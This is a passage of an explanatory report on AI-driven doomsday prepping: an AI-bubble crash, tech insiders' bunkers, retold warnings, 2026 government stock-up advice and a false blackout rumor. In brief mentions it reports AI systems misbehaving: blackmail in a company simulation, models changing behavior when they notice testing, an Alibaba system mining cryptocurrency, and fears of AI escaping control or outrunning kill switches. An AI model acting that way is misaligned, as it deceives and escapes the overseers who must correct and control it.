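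Lost tax revenue is a slower problem. The American government gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, so, as CitriniResearch points out, it would lose money if wages disappeared. But it can borrow, and it could tax profits or computing instead. In 2009 it lost a larger share of its receipts than the scenario assumes and kept paying benefits. States and cities have less freedom because nearly all states must balance their budgets. They would cut teachers, police and clinics just when people needed them, and households would notice those cuts well before any federal failure.

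### If the AI boom ends in a crash

A recession could also start if AI disappoints investors. They have paid for an enormous expansion of data centers, expecting AI to earn the money back. If they stop believing it will, share prices fall, building stops and companies that borrowed for it can't repay. Krugman noted that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

The US economy now depends a good deal on the AI boom. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on data-center construction, excluding the chips inside, reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the figure a year before. Factories had added 101,000 jobs in 2026, partly because of AI, after losing 113,000 in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend. If all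 of those jobs disappeared and none of the workers found another, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. If the boom ended, falling share prices and bad debts would do more damage than the loss of construction work.

In January 2026 the IMF warned that investors' hopes for AI might prove too high. It estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would cut global growth by 0.4 percentage points, leaving it at close to 3 percent. A month earlier, the Bank of England had warned that American share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble, and that AI companies were about to borrow on a huge scale. Gita Gopinath, until recently the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in October 2025 that a worse crash, as big as the dot-com one, would destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth and cut economic growth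 by about two percentage points.

A crash in AI stocks would probably cause a recession. The dot-com crash wiped out more than three-quarters of the value of the Nasdaq share index, and the recession that came with it lasted eight months. Unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent. An AI crash could be worse because more of the investment is borrowed this time and Americans hold more of their wealth in shares.

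An AI crash and the mass replacement of workers depend on opposite conditions, because companies that can't profit from AI won't use it to replace their staff for long. Both could still happen if AI worked well but became so cheap that its makers couldn't repay their investors. A prepper who cites both the AI bubble and mass job losses from AI as signs of collapse should explain which one he expects.

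### Unrest, and the difference between a slump and a collapse

Hardship means that some households lose their income while the wider economy keeps going. Young graduates looking for office jobs are already experiencing some of it. In a recession, output and employment fall nationwide for months or a few years. Neither is a collapse in the strict sense, because the systems that supply food, power and money keep working.

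Economists take both hardship and recession seriously. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Half expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. A month later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that the change AI brings could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster, with a risk of "large-scale job displacement". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) counts 16 Nobel laureates among the signatories. The Decoder also lists Krugman, who had compared the February panic to a radio play about Martians, and Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve in 2008. Some signatories work for AI companies, but Daron Acemoglu, who also signed, became known in this debate as a skeptic.

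The statement also mentions large gains in living standards, and it doesn't describe a breakdown of food supplies or public order. CitriniResearch's memo doesn't describe one either. The angriest protest in it is a three-week blockade of the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the memo concedes that "repricing is not the same as collapse".

The Depression was much worse than anything in that memo, yet American society did not collapse. People went hungry and troops drove protesting veterans out of Washington, but farms, railroads and power stations kept working. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux studied death records and found that mortality fell in those years for nearly every age group, although suicides rose. Mass unemployment doesn't cut off food and electricity as a long blackout would, so a government that can get money to the unemployed can keep them fed.

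In Germany, by contrast, about 6 million people were out of work in early 1932, and the Nazi vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth examined riots, strikes and demonstrations in Europe from 1919 to 2008 and found that unrest became more common when governments cut spending. Tyranny therefore has the best historical support of the preppers' fears about mass unemployment, and its likelihood would depend heavily on whether governments financially supported people who lost their jobs.

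## AI insiders who prepare, and how their warnings reach preppers

People who work in technology have worried for at least a decade that automation would lead to unrest, and some have bought land, guns and food in case it does. Preppers often treat this as evidence that the people closest to AI know something the public doesn't. In his spring 2026 warning on SurvivalBlog, James Wesley Rawles calls an interview titled *Why AI CEOs Are Building Bunkers* the most important link in the post.

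### Rich technologists and their refuges

In October 2016 The New Yorker published a profile of Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and, with Elon Musk, the young nonprofit OpenAI. In a passage that SFist (2016) reprinted, Altman told people from a startup that his hobbies were racing cars, flying rented planes and preparing for survival. He explained that his friends talked about the end of the world when they got drunk. He listed a synthetic virus as the first danger, because a Dutch lab had made bird flu highly contagious five years earlier. The other popular scenarios were an AI "that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and a piece of land in Big Sur, on the California coast. If a pandemic came, he planned to fly to Peter Thiel's house in New Zealand.

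AI was therefore one of Altman's worries, but his escape plan was for a pandemic. He also played the subject down. Most of his friends didn't think the world would actually end, he told Business Insider in an email, only that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". (A tail risk is a very unlikely event with severe consequences.)

A few months later Evan Osnos, a staff writer at The New Yorker, published an article about wealthy survivalists, which he discussed in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. The people he interviewed focused more on the aftermath of a crisis than on its cause. Two of them, Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, and Antonio García Martínez, formerly of Facebook, did not give AI as their reason for preparing. Huffman expected a temporary loss of government. He had eye surgery so he wouldn't depend on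 glasses or contact lenses, and kept food, guns and motorcycles for leaving town. García Martínez bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 election campaign because he feared American society was losing the shared beliefs that held it together.

Others who mentioned AI were afraid of how people would react to it. Osnos heard constant private talk about driverless trucks and what the displaced drivers might do to those responsible. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal who disliked the prepping trend, said his peers worried about "the pitchforks". Their fear looks less far-fetched since somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in 2026, an attack Zershaaneh Qureshi mentions in the introduction to a podcast episode about AI researchers.

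According to Business Insider, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance", such as a bunker. He compared this insurance to a safety blanket. Nobody has counted how many billionaires have it, but people still repeat his guess.

Bunker sellers are well placed to know what their customers fear. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Ron Hubbard of Atlas Survival Shelters told *The Atlantic* that he didn't think a single person had brought up AI, though many of his clients worked in tech (*It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper*, 2023). Even a technology billionaire he had recently worked with hadn't mentioned it. Hubbard said that what mattered was "nukes and Yellowstone and meteors". Customers may well answer differently after the incidents of 2026.

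Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that he thought OpenAI's researchers would need protection once they had built AGI. He expected governments to want the technology badly and worried about what they might do to the scientists. Entry would be optional. OpenAI isn't known to have built a bunker, and Sutskever left the company in 2024.

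Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground space at his compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Wired reported in 2023 that it would cover roughly 5,000 square feet, about twice the floor area of a typical new American house. Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter" and denied that it was a doomsday bunker, according to Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*. He has not said that it has anything to do with AI, but the article includes him among billionaires whom AI has made "more paranoid than ever".

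### AI-safety workers who prepare

A newer and less wealthy group does say it is preparing because of AI. Rob Price interviewed several of its members for Business Insider in August 2025, and Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear* summarizes his findings. An AI researcher whom Price calls Henry thought there was about a 50 percent chance that within a few years AI would be advanced enough to threaten humanity. He wanted to build a shelter with filtered air and three years of food because he feared germs designed with AI's help. Ulrik Horn had the same fear and founded a company, Fønix, to sell such shelters for $39,000 each. He was particularly worried about "mirror life", hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. James Norris had built what he calls a survival sanctuary at an undisclosed location in Southeast Asia and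 was offering to help others build their own.

Horn and Norris earn money from the fear they describe, as Rawles and Mike Adams do. Norris wants a worldwide organization to oversee advanced AI, and a halt to development if its makers can't prove it safe.

Other people in Price's article were preparing their finances for the changes they expected from AI, but in opposite ways. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement because he couldn't imagine leaving the money in an account until he was 60, when everything would look so different. Haroon Choudery, who used to work at Facebook, thought he had only a few years left to build wealth for his children before AI made his kind of work worthless. Bricken's choice would make sense to someone who expected either a catastrophe or so much abundance that nobody would need a pension.

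The philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, whom Price also interviewed, had slightly increased his savings because of AI. He warned that clever, like-minded people in Silicon Valley live and work together, read the same forums, and find it hard to give up an extreme view of AI once they are committed to it. If he is right, the number of worried researchers is weak evidence that their fears are justified, because their views aren't independent.

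### Stuhlmüller's two-week list

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, who called it plausible that AI-powered attacks would hit power, banking, water or the internet within a year, also gave the most practical insider advice. In his post on X, just after the French supermarket attack, he suggested being able to manage for two weeks. Tom's Guide set out his list and his prices:

| Need | What he recommended | His estimate of the cost |
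|---|---|---|
| Money | Enough cash for a few weeks of spending | |
| Internet | A small Starlink satellite terminal | $150, plus $10 a month on standby |
| Power for phones and laptops | A 1 kWh battery and a folding 400 W solar panel | $1,250 |
| Power for a refrigerator as well | A larger battery, three solar panels and a generator | $5,000 |
| Water | At least 14 gallons per person | |
| Food | Two weeks of food that keeps without refrigeration | |
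| News | A hand-crank radio that receives official weather and emergency broadcasts | |

Nothing on the list suggests a permanent collapse, since a few weeks of cash would be of little use to someone who expected the banks to be gone for good. Tom's Guide pointed out that Stuhlmüller gave no evidence for his one-year period, and that a power bank, some water and a few days of food would be a more realistic start for most households.

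### How a warning changes as people retell it

On 16 October, within days of Stuhlmüller's post, the technology site Futurism published *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026). According to the full headline, the experts are preparing for when AI "takes out the entire financial system". The headline referred to several experts instead of one man, presented one of his four possible targets as the whole forecast, and omitted the word "plausible". Landymore was more careful in the article itself, noting that nobody had confirmed a role for AI in the French attack.

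The Ukrainian news site TSN then retold Futurism's article. In the headline, *ИИ-апокалипсис на пороге*, TSN asks whether an AI apocalypse is on the doorstep, and in a subheading it calls the refrigerator attack an AI cyberattack, although it notes below that this is unconfirmed. TSN also says it would be an exaggeration to call a jump from refrigerators to power grids inevitable. Both outlets put the caution in the body and left it out of the headline, which is all that many people see of a shared link. In Spain, Xataka's *Silicon Valley está abrazando el preparacionismo* put Stuhlmüller next to Altman's supplies and Sutskever's bunker, which makes remarks from 2016, 2023 and 2026 look like a single trend.

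Press coverage has narrowed Altman's own list of threats in the same way. SFist introduced its 2016 report by saying that he foresaw an apocalypse caused by AI, although the passage it quotes mentions the bird flu virus first. The headline of The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* adds that he has them in case AI takes over, and Harrison Dupré describes his stockpile as a fallback after "AI-inflicted armageddon". The last two articles still quote Altman accurately, but their summaries leave out the virus.

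The most important example for preppers is the interview that Rawles recommends, in which the podcaster Chris Williamson talks to Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript on 2 April. StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* seems to list the same conversation under a title that doesn't mention bunkers.

| | Harris in the interview | Rawles in his post |
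|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A few companies own the economy, and people without jobs lose their political voice | A self-aware AI escapes and takes control |
| Time left | "No one knows", though he thinks AI companies plan to automate their own research within a year | Perhaps months, so 2026 may be the last chance to move and stock up |
| Blackmail by an AI | Something that happened in a simulation of a company | One of several "recent revelations", with no mention of a simulation |
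| Signs of a mind | Models that notice they are being tested and change their behavior | "Signs of self-awareness" |
| Bunkers | A few sentences, with no names or evidence | The title of his most important link |
| What to do | Pass laws, agree on international limits, boycott unsafe companies | Move to a farm with its own spring, store food, pray |

Harris says that AI company leaders are building bunkers "all over the place", but he urges people not to and calls it defecting on the future. Rawles therefore uses the interview to support the kind of retreat that Harris argues against. He doesn't hide this, since he asks his readers to watch all two hours. He could fairly reply that a family can move house but can't negotiate a treaty with China. Harris admits that one person, one company or even one country can't do much alone, but he argues that enough people acting together could. He points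 out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on smallpox vaccines during the Cold War.

A few sentences about bunkers might end up in a title because campaigners who want laws have to compete for attention with everything else on YouTube, and a bunker or a trick attracts more attention than a liability rule. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established video maker got 1.6 million. ControlAI's partners have used titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

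### Barrat's "bug out" houses and the warnings of 2023

SurvivalBlog has also repeatedly used a quotation from James Barrat, who wrote the 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. Barrat warned in 2014 that AI could surpass human intelligence within a decade, according to WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026). In the quotation, he says it is alarming how many highly placed people in AI have told him about retreats, "sort of 'bug out' houses", to which they could flee. SurvivalBlog made this its quote of the day in May 2023, the month when news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, so readers would naturally have taken it as a comment on the new chatbots. But SurvivalBlog had already printed it in a numbered daily series, probably around January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If Barrat meant the people he interviewed for his book, the houses belonged to researchers of the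 early 2010s. Neither post gives a date or source for the quotation, and Barrat names nobody in it, so it's impossible to tell how many such people he had met or what they were afraid of.

Rawles's long 2023 post, signed JWR, included more of the policy demands made by its sources. He quotes a newspaper report on the March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. He also mentions that Hinton was urging restraint, and links to an essay demanding a complete shutdown. The letter's signatories also wanted laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Rawles doesn't discuss those proposals. His practical suggestions are for households, including a printed set of encyclopedias for every homeschooling family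 in case AI rewrites the historical record. By spring 2026, his warning no longer included the call for a pause.

Insiders and preppers both use science fiction to talk about AI. Rawles first came across the idea as a teenager in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which a computer helps people, and he names Skynet as the version he fears. Harris uses HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to explain the Alibaba system that began mining cryptocurrency. Williamson thought such films had done harm by teaching people to dismiss a real warning as fiction, but they seem to have made the warning easier for Rawles to believe.

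Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that is foreign to most people, so those who want to reach the public turn the probabilities into images. In a 2023 television interview transcribed in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Harris's colleague Aza Raskin asked the presenter, Lester Holt, to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash. "Leave me at the gate!" Holt answered. Raskin kept the numbers, and when Holt asked for his own view, he said he didn't know. But the comparison makes the estimates sound as if they came from people who had built and inspected the systems. They came from a survey of researchers who had published on AI. Most had not built the systems in question, and none had seen one cause the kind of disaster they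 were estimating. Rawles's 2026 warning contains no probability.

### Whether preparing means knowing

The first issue of The AI Prepper, a newsletter that began in 2026, shows how preppers can draw conclusions from insiders' alarm. Its writer had seen posts on X from unnamed "tech insiders", one of whom wrote that readers with the same knowledge wouldn't be sleeping. Others advised people to learn to forage and to stock up. Then Mrinank Sharma, whom the newsletter calls Anthropic's head of safety, resigned and wrote that the world was in peril. The writer wondered what hope there was for everyone else if such well-connected people were giving up. The newsletter leaves out Sharma's explanation that the peril came from a whole series of connected crises, not just AI.

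A refuge costs a very rich person little relative to his wealth. Someone with $10 billion who spends $10 million on a shelter uses a thousandth of his fortune, the same share as $200 for a household worth $200,000. Two of Costco's emergency food buckets cost about that much. If the billionaire would give half his fortune to survive a disaster that would otherwise kill him, a shelter that was sure to work would be worth buying once the chance of needing it rose above 0.2 percent. Osnos heard this reasoning from Justin Kan, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. A hedge-fund friend had told Kan that the expected value of an "escape hatch" abroad would be very high if Donald Trump turned out to be a dictator, though the friend didn't claim to know that he would.

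Refuges are also so common among the rich that owning one is only weak evidence of secret knowledge. Suppose, following Hoffman's guess, that half of the billionaires with no special knowledge own one, and that 80 percent of those with secret knowledge of a grave danger do. A reader who thought it 10 percent likely that a particular billionaire had such knowledge should raise that to about 15 percent on learning of his bunker.

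Douglas Rushkoff, a technology writer whom several billionaires once invited to the desert to assess their bunker plans, offers another explanation in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*. He thinks they now see winning as earning enough to insulate themselves from the damage they do by earning it. A bunker would then reflect how its owner thinks about other people. Levchin used to ask friends with such plans how much they had given to the local homeless shelter. Rushkoff and Levchin may be too hard on people who simply like to be ready, but neither explanation assumes that these people know anything secret.

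A bunker would also be as useless as Rawles's farm against the superintelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky describes, so an executive who privately agreed with Yudkowsky would gain nothing by building a bunker. If an executive's bunker shows anything about his beliefs, he probably expects something he could survive, such as a riot, an epidemic or a few bad months.

### What a resignation can show

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that the industry was "gambling with our lives". The post spread so widely that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why so many earlier warnings had not. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he means what he says, and better evidence than a shelter would be, because leaving a job is more public and usually costs more. However, he had been at Anthropic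 only a short time and may not have had much there to give up.

He was also in a position to know what his colleagues believed. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that many researchers at the two companies do think increasingly powerful AI could wipe out humanity. The researchers could still be wrong. People who work inside a laboratory can see how fast the models improve and how carefully the company tests them, but that work doesn't show them how well society would recover from a disaster.

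Most of Coxon's stated reasons were also already public. On NBC's *Meet the Press* he pointed to the speed of recent progress and to the attack on Hugging Face, which had been in the news since July, as Ma reports. He expected AI systems' abilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. He also said that a kill switch would probably still work on many systems, although there are many switches and a swarm loose across the internet might get beyond them. He called for global coordination. Someone who repeats only that an insider quit in fear leaves out his view that people could probably still turn many systems off.

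Other insiders shared Coxon's fears but stayed at AI companies or returned to them. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic despite his own high estimate of the risk. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee within days of Coxon's announcement. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Coxon apparently thought he could do more good by leaving, and Christiano by going back, so it is hard to judge from either man's choice of employer how large he thinks the danger is.

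## Government advice to stock up, and why it was read as a warning

In mid-October 2026, Andreas Stuhlmüller advised his followers to be able to manage for two weeks. Over the next three weeks, the British government and the European Commission both published advice about keeping three days of household supplies, and Fox News reported that the Pentagon wanted its bases to last 90 days without outside help. The three-day advice was about household readiness and the Pentagon was planning for war, but many people still took the announcements as a sign that officials knew a disaster was coming. By mid-November, a false story about a three-month national blackout had spread widely on TikTok.

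### What governments asked for

Britain launched its "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October. The *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) recommends three days of food that needs no refrigeration or cooking, three litres of drinking water per person per day, a torch, a radio and some cash. It suggests checking the cupboards first and adding an item or two on ordinary shopping trips. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), uses severe weather as its example of an emergency. The campaign's website, *Are you emergency ready?* (2026), also mentions cyberattacks.

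The European Commission's guidelines followed on 3 November. They are non-binding advice to national governments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises*. They cover the first 72 hours of a crisis, lessons for young children, the needs of disabled people and how officials should talk about risks. According to HuffPost Greece, Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner who presented them, used stronger language, saying Europeans had to be ready for the worst, even an armed conflict in Europe.

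Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Pentagon's FORTRESS America program on 30 September, calling it the nation's "insurance policy". It is meant to keep American forces supplied if an enemy or a disaster cuts off power, fuel or parts.

On 2 December, Britain also advised people to open a second bank account "in case of cyber shutdown", according to *AI 'prepping' for the medium term* (2026), which Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote that day. An account at another bank would have helped the TSB customers who lost access to their money in 2018.

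| Advice | Who it is for | How long | Hazards | Is AI among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS America, 30 September | US military bases | 90 days, in internal documents | War, broken supply chains, cyberattacks | Not one of its five areas of work |
| Be Ready, 22 October | British households | 3 days | Severe weather, cyberattacks | No |
| European Commission guidelines, 3 November | National authorities, who advise households | 72 hours | Natural disasters, long power cuts, cyberattacks, geopolitical crises | No |
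| Second bank account, 2 December | British bank customers | No period | "Cyber shutdown" | Not in Madhavapeddy's summary |

The hazards the table lists for the Commission come from Mediafax's *Blackout pe 17 noiembrie* (2026), a Romanian news report. The Commission comes closest to mentioning AI when it refers to "technological risks" in describing the wider strategy behind the guidelines (European Commission, 2026).

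Cyberattacks are the only hazard that all four texts mention. Readers who already believed that AI was about to make cyberattacks much worse could therefore connect each text to AI, and some journalists made the link themselves. The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026) listed artificial intelligence among the threats Britain faces, along with drought, flooding, Russia and Iran. The conservative site PJ Media went further, mentioning Britain's three days of food alongside "AI-driven cyberattacks" and AI executives' private plans for a catastrophe.

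### Why the timing looked suspicious

Most of the advice was old, but several governments seemed to be giving it at the same time, which is unusual. Britain had published household advice since May 2024, and the Cabinet Office said much of it hadn't changed. The European Commission had first urged a 72-hour kit in March 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported at the time.

The British campaign was planned before October, so it was not a response to anything that happened that month. The Financial Times had revealed the plan in August, according to *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food* (Midlane, 2026). Keir Starmer's government had meant to launch it earlier in the year, but his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, postponed it because he feared it would make a gloomy start to his time in office. He is unlikely to have delayed it for that reason if he had known that a disaster was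 weeks away.

Ministers remembered the empty shelves of 2020 and tried to launch the advice without causing a run on the shops, so they scheduled no interviews. According to The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026), the defense secretary, Wes Streeting, revealed that the launch was imminent only when journalists questioned him at a weapons factory. Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water* reports that he insisted no specific threat lay behind the advice and said people should be "alert but not alarmed". He also asked how people would cope if the payment systems at their supermarket went down. Around the same time, the government took some of its own websites offline because of a newly discovered software flaw, a routine precaution that was badly timed.

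The government had an ordinary reason to act. According to Fakti.bg's *Britons urged to stock up on food, radios amid cyberattacks*, a survey of 10,791 people earlier in 2026 found that only 13 percent felt prepared for an emergency that cut them off from essential services, only 23 percent owned an FM radio, and 84 percent wanted more information from the authorities.

Suspicious readers were right that European governments think the world has become more dangerous, and Lahbib said so openly. But that is a judgment about the next several years, and it doesn't imply that anyone in Brussels or London knows of a particular coming event.

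### Three days, thirty days, ninety days

The 90-day figure reached the public on 25 October, when Fox News Digital reported on internal Pentagon documents. Cook's Newsweek article *What is FORTRESS?* (2026) attributes it to Hegseth's memo, but IBTimes UK's *'It's an Intolerable Risk'* found no publicly released directive confirming it.

The next day, Dan Bongino, a conservative broadcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, discussed the plan on his podcast. He told listeners to get an emergency radio, batteries, water filters and food. "You have to make 'Fortress my house,'" he said, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-FBI Deputy Director Issues Chilling Warning to Americans* (2026). He had left the bureau about nine months before Hegseth announced FORTRESS and was commenting on a public news story, but his old job made the advice sound like inside information.

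Reports disagree about how many days of supplies Bongino recommended. RadarOnline says at least three. *Ex-FBI boss tells Americans to take warnings to stock up seriously* (CLG News, 2026), which reposts a Daily Mail story, gives the same figure and says he wanted Americans to do what European governments were advising. But late on 27 October, *3 days went to 30 days* (Mark, 2026), a post on a financial blog, said Bongino was calling for 30 days, citing a post on X from Bongino Report, a news site that bears his name.

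The quotations from the broadcast in these reports don't include a number. The three-day version could be a reporter's assumption, carried over from the British advice, and the 30-day version could be a headline writer's. The speaker may also have mentioned both. The difference matters because governments recommend three days to everyone, while 30 days is one day short of Chris Ellis's threshold for a "resilient citizen".

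In Natural News' *The Warnings Are Real* (2026), published on 29 October, Mike Adams described Bongino's 30-day warning as a useful message with "a credibility problem", under a headline saying that 30 days "is not enough". The figure in circulation had grown tenfold in the week since Britain asked for three days of tinned food.

St. Clair (2026), who posted on X as "Doc St. Clair" and said he had worked in American intelligence, argued in *Your window to prepare, even with the basics, is closing* that by the time governments tell citizens to prepare, they have already secured their own leaders. He said wealthy people had been buying remote refuges for years, and he called the 90 days for military bases the "loudest signal" so far. From this he predicted that over the next several weeks official advice would increase from three days to a week, then to a few weeks, then to months.

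That prediction has failed so far. A week later the Commission repeated its 2025 recommendation of 72 hours. Japan's disaster minister planned to urge households, starting on 2 November, to keep at least three days of supplies for natural disasters. Sweden recommends seven days "in case of crisis or war", but RadarOnline was already reporting that on the day St. Clair wrote. Britain's December advice was about bank accounts and didn't extend the three-day recommendation.

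Comparing a base to a household is also misleading. A base has to keep working when everything around it has failed, because that is when the country would most need its aircraft and troops. A household's three days of supplies are meant to last until help arrives.

The Pentagon isn't close to being ready, either. A senior defense official told reporters on 20 October that the department was still working out the costs for about 500 installations, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the wider goal could take decades. Such a slow program would have been no use to planners who expected the grid to fail in November. Hegseth sounds far more urgent in his memo, where he promises that FORTRESS will be fully operational "within months", according to WTKR's *FORTRESS America* (2026). Someone who had read only the memo could reasonably have wondered what the hurry was. Kyrylenko's *FORTRESS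 America* (2026), in The New American, took the plan as preparation for war on American soil.

### The blackout due on 17 November

In mid-September, FEMA announced a test of the Emergency Alert System, which would interrupt radio and television for about a minute on 17 November. American law requires a national test at least once every three years. Social media users turned the announcement into a false story that the power would go off that day and stay off for 90 days, a figure taken from the Pentagon plan.

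A TikTok post from 14 November showed President Trump announcing the blackout from the White House briefing room. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found the original footage, from 9 November, in which he did not announce a blackout. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the account that posted the altered video used it to encourage people to buy cryptocurrency before the blackout. Snopes, another fact-checking site, found similar videos on Facebook and Instagram.

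Snopes also traced part of the rumor to *The Simpsons*, according to IBTimes UK's *November 17 Blackout Panic Goes Global* (2026). In a 2023 episode, Springfield loses power and a diary page shows the date 17 November. Mediafax points out that the episode doesn't match the rumored date, because its blackout happens six days before Thanksgiving, and in 2026 that day is 20 November.

AI's role in the rumor varied. Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026) quotes a widely shared message in which hackers break into everything connected to the internet, bank balances drop to zero, and the internet stays off for three months "while an advanced AI system fixes vulnerabilities". An Italian fact-checking site, whose findings Mediafax reports, found a different underlying idea, that AI might escape human control and the only remedy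 would be to switch off the internet and the power grid for a few days. This is James Wesley Rawles's "Grid-Drop Coup De Grace" on a much shorter timescale. The fact-checkers acknowledged that experts take the risks of advanced AI seriously, but found no official plan, Italian or European, for storing food against a runaway AI.

The story also drew on a real emergency order. On 26 August Trump had declared a national emergency over the security of the power grid, because foreign-made equipment might contain digital backdoors. *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not*, a local news explainer from Tucson, suggests that the order added to the confusion. The order doesn't mention a blackout in November.

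### Five outages in six days

What made the rumor believable to many people was a run of real failures just before the date, and on it.

| Date | What failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 November | Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and other services | A technical network fault |
| 13 November | Air traffic control systems, which grounded all US flights for part of the day | Work by a contractor upgrading a router in Arkansas |
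| 16 November | Services at several large banks | Technical faults |
| 17 November | Apple services, including Apple Pay | A technical fault |
| 17 November | The internal network of the National Security Agency | A technical fault |

Watford (2026) reports most of these causes in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, an article for the news service Stateline. Federal officials said they had found no evidence linking the failures, and Microsoft denied a cyberattack. FEMA answered the rumor on Facebook with a joke about fan theories and an assurance that "there is no secret emergency happening here".

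The companies and agencies were explaining their own failures, and an organization hacked by a foreign power might prefer to blame a router, so it is fair to want details. Those details exist for the flights, the most disruptive of the five failures. American listed companies also have to tell the securities regulator about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is serious. Five unrelated faults in six days is an awkward coincidence, but large computer systems break down often, and the public was paying unusual attention that week. A banking app that wouldn't load on any other Monday would have made little news.

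News about Iran made it harder to stay calm. On 16 November CNN reported that, according to American intelligence, Iran was developing plans for a possible attack on senior officials in Washington with a radioactive "dirty bomb" or a chemical weapon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he did not believe there was an imminent threat, and Iran denied the report.

### How many people stocked up

Survival Frog, an online shop for emergency food and equipment, reported that its sales rose 450 percent between 27 October and 16 November compared with the weeks before. Its founder, Byron Walker, told Lotz that most of the recent buyers were new customers, that food sold best, and that competitors saw the same trend.

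This is weak evidence for a national rush. The company didn't give its sales in dollars, and a small shop can multiply its sales with a few thousand orders. It also didn't say which earlier weeks it was comparing with. Its founder benefits if people think everyone is buying, and his account of his competitors was second-hand.

The evidence from bigger shops is patchy. Krystal Christensen, the prepping coach known as CharminglyFrugal, filmed a Costco in Utah with only a few boxes of generators left. Lotz describes Costco's sales of rice, canned goods and water as "reportedly surging", but the company didn't answer questions about this from the public radio network NPR. Derrick James, a prepper in rural Maine who makes videos and writes books, said that an emergency radio he mentioned sold out on Amazon within two days, and that military-style ready meals had doubled in price there.

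Prepper channels grew. Christensen said that engagement with her posts had more than doubled, and she guessed that ten times as many people were asking her questions. Many were in their teens and twenties and wanted to know what to do if the power went out. But watching a video takes little effort, and Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, warned Watford against treating viral posts as a sign that the public's beliefs had changed. He said the average conspiracy theory fails to catch on.

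There was clearly some kind of rush to stock up among people who hadn't prepared before, but its size is unknown. The next FEMA household survey will be a better guide than claims from shops or influencers.

### "My answer to that is no"

When asked in an interview on 2 November, Trump said that the country was strong and "we will not have those kind of problems", according to Axios reporter Walker. Two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that friends had asked him about bunkers and emergency supplies. "My answer to that is no," he said. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin also told Americans they did not need to stockpile for widespread disruptions, according to PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026).

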